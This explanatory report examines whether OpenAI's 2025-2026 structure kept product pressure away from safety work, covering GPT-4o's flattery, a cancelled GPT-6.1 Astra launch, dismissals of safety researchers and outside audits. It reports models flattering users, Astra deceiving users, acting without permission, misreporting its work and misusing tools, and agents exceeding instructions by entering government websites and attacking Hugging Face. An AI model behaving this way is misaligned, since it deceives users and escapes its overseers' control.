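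Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI alignment, also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees Altman. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. When it announced the appointment, the Foundation described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the AI industry's safeguards were adequate.

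## Did the structure keep product pressure away from safety work?

The 2025 structure only partly kept product pressure away from safety work. Product pressure is the push to release sooner, loosen limits or shape a model's behaviour to gain users or revenue. Simo did not manage safety staff, so she could not put that pressure on them as their boss, but Altman, who was responsible for both growth and safety, still could. The structure also did not stop OpenAI from training models to please users. The clearest case of OpenAI giving up a launch for safety reasons came in September 2026, after the structure had ended.

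The debate began before Simo arrived. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

### Where should safety staff sit?

The case for separation is that Simo, whose job was to increase ChatGPT's use and revenue, could not set the budgets or judge the performance of the people testing the products she wanted to launch. Hiring her also gave Altman more time for safety.

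Both halves of the company still reported to Altman, who had to show investors that OpenAI could earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation. Nothing required him to use any time the split freed up for safety work, and in March 2026 he gave up direct oversight of it.

Chen argued for integration in July 2026, when he put the safety teams under Glaese. He wrote in a memo quoted by The Next Web that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Suppose testers discover two weeks before a launch that a model falsely reports finishing tasks. They can ask for a delay or add a filter that catches some of the false reports, but the problem probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model, and retraining takes time. A safety researcher who had worked with the training team from the start might have noticed that training was rewarding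 the model for claiming success. Some safety measures, such as not training directly on a model's written reasoning, have to be in place during training.

Chen also wrote in the memo, according to Zeff, that "demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter. This supports his plan to reorganise safety, since shorter cycles make a final checkpoint less useful. But the faster schedule could just as well have been a reason to slow down, which helps his critics.

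Critics say a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's summary. Companies judge research managers largely by the models they produce. A tester who asks for another month is asking her manager to delay the manager's own project, and the manager can decide before anyone outside research hears about the request.

OpenAI could reply that safety staff had no formal veto under either arrangement. They always had to rely on persuasion, and a researcher who understands the model may be easier to persuade than a chief executive. This is a fair answer to the claim that safety staff lost the power to block a launch, but not to the complaint about access, because Jain does not report directly to Altman, as Heidecke did in 2025.

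The critics also worry about pressures unrelated to products. A researcher may want to move fast because a rival laboratory is ahead or because the work is exciting, whether or not the model will make money. Keeping safety staff away from Applications doesn't address those pressures.

### ChatGPT's flattery, before Simo

OpenAI's best-documented failure of this kind happened in April 2025, less than two weeks before Altman announced Simo's appointment. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas.

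OpenAI explained in a post in early May that the update had included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the users who had tried the update seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update within days. In November, The New York Times reported that users in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

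OpenAI did not name the person who approved the update. Safety Systems already reported directly to Altman at the time, but this did not prevent the mistake. The pressure came through the measurements OpenAI used to decide whether a model had improved, so no product manager needed to overrule a safety tester, and a change in reporting lines would not have removed it.

### The "code red" and the contest for resources

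Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, when Simo was running Applications and safety still reported to him. ChatGPT faced growing competition from Google, and Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving it. Dataconomy traces a wider change in OpenAI's strategy to that memo.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted OpenAI to make better use of signals from users. User ratings had contributed to the flattery problem eight months earlier, although OpenAI had since added tests for flattery. The newspaper also described a divide at OpenAI between people who put ChatGPT's popularity first and those who prioritized research. Altman gave the order himself, so the product pressure came from the executive then directly responsible for safety. OpenAI has not said what its safety staff advised.

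In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior staff were leaving as OpenAI put ChatGPT ahead of longer-term research. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quoted a person familiar with the company's research, who said that original "blue-sky research" had become "quite tough" and that work outside the central teams was "increasingly political". According to a summary by TechBriefly (2026), OpenAI had refused or reduced funding for researchers whose projects did not involve language models, and the teams behind Sora and DALL-E were short of resources.

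Chen disagreed. He told the Financial Times that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research, and that combining research with real-world use improved the science by speeding up feedback.

The complaints show that product pressure from ChatGPT could affect research even though Simo did not manage the researchers. They are weaker evidence that it affected safety work, because the projects that lost out were mostly exploratory research or image and video models. Sora was also a consumer product, so OpenAI was partly choosing one product over another.

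According to TechBriefly, the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and wrote to colleagues about a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. Simo had started only weeks before he left, so the tension probably predates her. Cunningham worked on economics, but safety researchers' findings can also embarrass the company.

### The plan for an adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president of product policy who had opposed the plan. She had doubted, among other things, that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised and gave a different reason, which she disputed.

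OpenAI missed its planned launch dates for adult mode, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The objectors got what they wanted, at least for a time, but their arguments may not have been the main cause, because OpenAI was short of compute that month and was also closing Sora.

This was a clearer conflict over a product than the code red was, but it was not between Simo and an independent safety team. Altman had announced the feature himself, and the best-known objector worked on product policy. The Preparedness Framework did not support her objection either, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

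### A cancelled launch after the merger

The strongest evidence for Chen's side is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The Associated Press called this a delay, but Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the release and would work on the safety of later models instead.

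Jain told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. It did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, which would have made it attractive to customers.

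Neither account names the person who made the decision, but the objection succeeded even though there were two managers between Jain and Altman by then. The critics could still be right that leverage was reduced, since it could have been reduced without being eliminated, but the outcome should make them less confident.

The circumstances were unusual, however. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump. Another incident would have been very damaging. Cancelling also had a drawback, because Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day and would have benefited from having a new model to show.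 Still, we cannot tell from this case how the merged organisation would behave when nobody outside is paying attention.

The testers also had stronger evidence at the second launch. In April 2025 some testers felt that GPT-4o was off, but the numbers looked good enough to release it. In September 2026 the testers had poor results on alignment tests. Any manager would find it harder to dismiss an objection backed by numbers, and this may have mattered more than who the testers reported to.

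### Three dismissals and a resignation

Days after the cancellation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not publish the details.

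The three replied in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while it investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
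- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his own reporting line and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

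They also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a comment quoted by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, said he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he sensibly asked what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

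Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other staff from raising concerns. Safety researchers often need to talk to outside experts, and those who remain may now be unsure how much they can say. If Balesni's account is accurate, keeping his managers informed did not protect him. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help whatever the reason for the dismissals.

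But the dispute is weak evidence of product pressure. It was about confidential information, an incident investigation and the design of future models. Neither side has said that it involved a launch date, a feature or revenue, or that a product executive was responsible for the decision. The "interests of OpenAI as a corporation" could include its trade secrets, legal position and reputation.

David Robinson's resignation that same week has more to do with launches. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to ifanr. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon,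 2026), he told NPR that the "culture is broken".

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026) and that the failures were growing with the models' capabilities. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

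His criticism, coming from someone whose job depended on the pace of launches, is evidence that this pace affected safety work. It isn't evidence that the July merger caused the problem, because he described a culture that had relied on trial and error for years. One of his main examples, the Hugging Face attack, also began in testing rather than in a product OpenAI had rushed to customers.

### Outside assessors and auditors

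Outside assessors can report a problem without first convincing Jain, Glaese, Chen and Altman, but they depend on OpenAI for access. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had given them data on only one week of the operation and had limited their access in other ways.

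On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get ongoing access similar to an employee's. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments, which include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

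Transluce, a research group that builds tools for studying AI systems, agreed to a six-week pilot. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine the tests that the company runs on its models after their main training, to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The pilot could reveal a weakness that a reorganisation would not, because a safety team with excellent access to Altman can still give him bad advice if its tests are poor.

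The assessors will publish their own findings, but under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Both terms are reasonable because a report might expose trade secrets or describe a flaw that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it. But if OpenAI launches a model during the delay, customers will be using it before they can read any warning in the report.

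Many safety researchers told NPR (2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more positive about the choice of assessors, calling them credible and welcoming the investigations, but he agreed that the assessors would not have the promised access. Six weeks inside one part of the company is much less than the ongoing, employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

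OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

OpenAI already has safety teams, so the auditors could make more difference. With enough access, they could check what outsiders currently cannot, such as whether Altman followed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-6 Astra. How much they will examine is still unclear, because the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
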